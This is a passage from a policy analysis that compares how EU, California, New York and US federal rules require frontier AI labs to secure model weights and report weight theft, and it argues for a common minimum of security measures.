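A developer is supposed to test its defenses against insiders with periodic "personnel integrity testing". The code doesn't define the term, but a lab could, for example, send approvers suspicious requests for access to catch any who approve them carelessly.

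The code bars a developer from storing or analyzing outside evaluators' test queries without their permission. This keeps the tests valid, because the developer can't train a model on the questions, but it also works against the code's security aims. Logs of those queries are one of the few ways to catch an intruder who uses an evaluator's account, as outsiders reportedly did to reach Claude Mythos Preview. Evaluators could solve this by letting the developer record who logs in, when and from where, but not the queries.

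### Reports to the AI Office

Before a developer puts a model on the EU market, it has to send the AI Office a report that states its Security Goal, lists its security measures and explains how they meet the goal. The code mentions RAND's 2024 report as one possible yardstick. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates its report to the AI Office at least every six months. The developer publishes only a summary, which can omit details that would help an attacker.

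Because the reporting deadline depends on the model's release, a lab that keeps a powerful model for its own research might never file a report on it. The lab must still protect the weights throughout development, but the AI Office might see only the lab's general safety framework. The SL5 Task Force expects the most valuable models to be kept for labs' own research.

The code is clearer about theft. A developer must report the exfiltration of model weights within five days of becoming aware of it, even if nobody was hurt. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after resolving the incident. The definition covers any unauthorized transfer of weights from secure storage and has no requirement that they be readable, so the theft of an encrypted file appears to count.

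Under the code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures and repaired the harm "if possible". A lab could therefore treat a theft as resolved while the thief still had the model. The five days begin only when the lab notices the theft, which took Google more than a year and a half in Linwei Ding's case.

The AI Office also needs people who can judge what labs send it. The chairs of the drafting groups wrote in July 2025 that they expected the rules to apply to about 5 to 15 developers. They supported increasing the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

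### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

According to the legislature's official digest on CalMatters, such a developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer stops "internal or external parties" from altering or moving "unreleased model weights" without permission. "Unreleased" presumably refers to the weights rather than the service, so the requirement would cover a model that customers can query but not download.

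The law doesn't list security measures or mention encryption, keys or approval by a second person. It distinguishes between people only as "internal or external parties." A developer could comply by honestly describing weak security, but it must follow the framework it publishes. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, but may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Redaction is reasonable, since a public list of who can access the weights would help a thief, but it may leave outsiders unable to tell whether a lab is keeping its promise.

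SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but unauthorized access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A lab that discovered a foreign agency had copied its best model would not have to report the theft under this clause until someone died or was injured as a result, which might be years later.

This choice fits the law's limited aims. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature says it intends to create more transparency. But a theft is one of the things officials would most want to know about early, while other labs can still look for the same intruder.

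### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says that large frontier developers must implement, publish and follow safety frameworks, much as they must in California.

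The earlier text listed unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights among the events that could count as a reportable safety incident, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53. New York probably also adopted California's definition of an incident, in which case a lab there won't have to report a theft unless it leads to someone being hurt.

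New York gives developers 72 hours to report a qualifying incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final act includes no third-party audits or whistleblower protections, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. The missing whistleblower protections may matter more than the smaller fines, because an employee who knows about an unregistered copy of the weights is often a regulator's best source.

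New York's law could still become the more demanding of the two because it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department might use that experience to turn a general duty into specific requirements for weights.

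| Question | EU code, under the AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it treat key holders, staff and query users differently? | Partly | No | Apparently not |
| Does it prescribe measures or outcomes? | Objectives, each with a default measure | Neither; the developer follows its own framework | The same, unless the department adds rules |
| Who checks? | The AI Office | The attorney general | The attorney general and the Department of Financial Services |
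| Must a lab report a theft? | Yes, within five days of learning of it | Only after death or injury, within 15 days | Probably the same condition, within 72 hours |
| What is the maximum fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, less than the company's revenue for half an hour. The state fines alone are too small to justify spending more on security. They may matter more because they give prosecutors a reason to investigate, and the company would want to avoid the scandal.

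### The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025

The federal government came closest to regulating weights directly in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Commerce Department issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework dealt mainly with AI chips, but it also placed export controls on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

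A company generally needed a license to send such weights abroad. An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries move them to many destinations without a license if they met security conditions for storage. The rule didn't restrict publishing open weights.

The storage conditions were the more useful part for preventing theft. An export license requirement doesn't stop thieves, but a developer might apply for a license to serve customers from an overseas data center, and each such site adds a copy of the weights to guard. The export control applied to moving the weights, so it didn't stop foreign customers from querying a model that stayed in the United States. In effect, it treated copies of the weights differently from inference-only access.

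Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It called the rule too complex and bureaucratic and promised a replacement.

No general federal requirement to secure weights seems to have replaced it by early December 2026. At the end of September, President Trump announced that technology executives had agreed to voluntary AI standards. On November 18, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were still urging the White House to adopt strong security standards for autonomous AI agents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

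The US government has strong powers over access to models. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, using what the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office calls an "infrequently used authority". The government can also punish thieves under federal law, as it did Linwei Ding. But no general federal rule appears to penalize a lab for leaving its best model unencrypted.

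### Representative Khanna's letters

Because companies have no duty to report thefts, members of Congress have to ask about them. On September 30, 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and information on their defenses. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* describes the letters, which Reuters saw.

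Khanna argued that a country's security has never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies. He also warned, less convincingly, that the theft of one advanced model could wipe out the American lead over China with a single click. That is probably too strong, because the thief would still lack the know-how to build the next model.

The five companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and they don't seem to have given a substantive public reply since. As a member of the minority party, Khanna couldn't compel them to reply by himself. The companies may have answered privately, which would be sensible if their answers described current weaknesses.

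Alper notes that few cases of stolen weights are known. This could mean that thefts are rare, that labs haven't noticed them, or that labs have kept quiet. Replies to Khanna would help only with the last possibility, but an honest "none that we know of" from five companies would still be better evidence than the present silence.

### Fixed requirements or developer discretion

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues for binding requirements. The advocacy group objects that SB 53 mostly holds developers to policies they write themselves and can later revise. It wants federal agencies to be able to turn the industry's best practices into formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and enforce them. RAND's list of SL3 controls would be an obvious starting point for those standards.

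Anthropic's experience supports the objection. Shortly before it activated ASL-3, the company narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders. SB 53 wasn't law yet, but it would allow a developer to make a similar change today, as long as the developer published the new version with a justification.

Competition strengthens the case for a common minimum. Isolated networks and short access lists slow research, so a lab that adopts them alone may fall behind a less careful rival. That minimum would slow both. It would also make labs take account of the harm an attack with a stolen model could do to people who have no dealings with them.

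The case for discretion is that technical rules quickly become outdated and labs work differently. Had a regulator in 2024 made enclaves the main defense for weights on customers' premises, labs would have invested heavily in hardware that researchers broke cheaply the next year. A single cap on outgoing data would also work poorly, because text and video services need very different limits. RAND's own experts disagreed about what SL4 and SL5 require, so a legislature that fixed those levels in law would have to guess at the right requirements.

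These arguments apply to different measures, so a good rule could accommodate both. Any lab can keep a register of its copies, encrypt stored weights, require two people to approve a change to the key policy, and report a theft. These measures don't depend on the model's architecture or the latest chip, and a lab would find it hard to justify omitting them. The size of an outbound limit and the choice of enclave are better left to the developer, who should have to justify them to someone with enough expertise to challenge them.

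The EU code comes close to this division, though it lacks the two-person rule. SB 53 leaves nearly everything to the developer. The easiest way to improve the state laws would be to require labs to report stolen weights even if no one has been injured. This change would need no new technology, wouldn't slow research, and would give other labs a chance to check for the same intruder.
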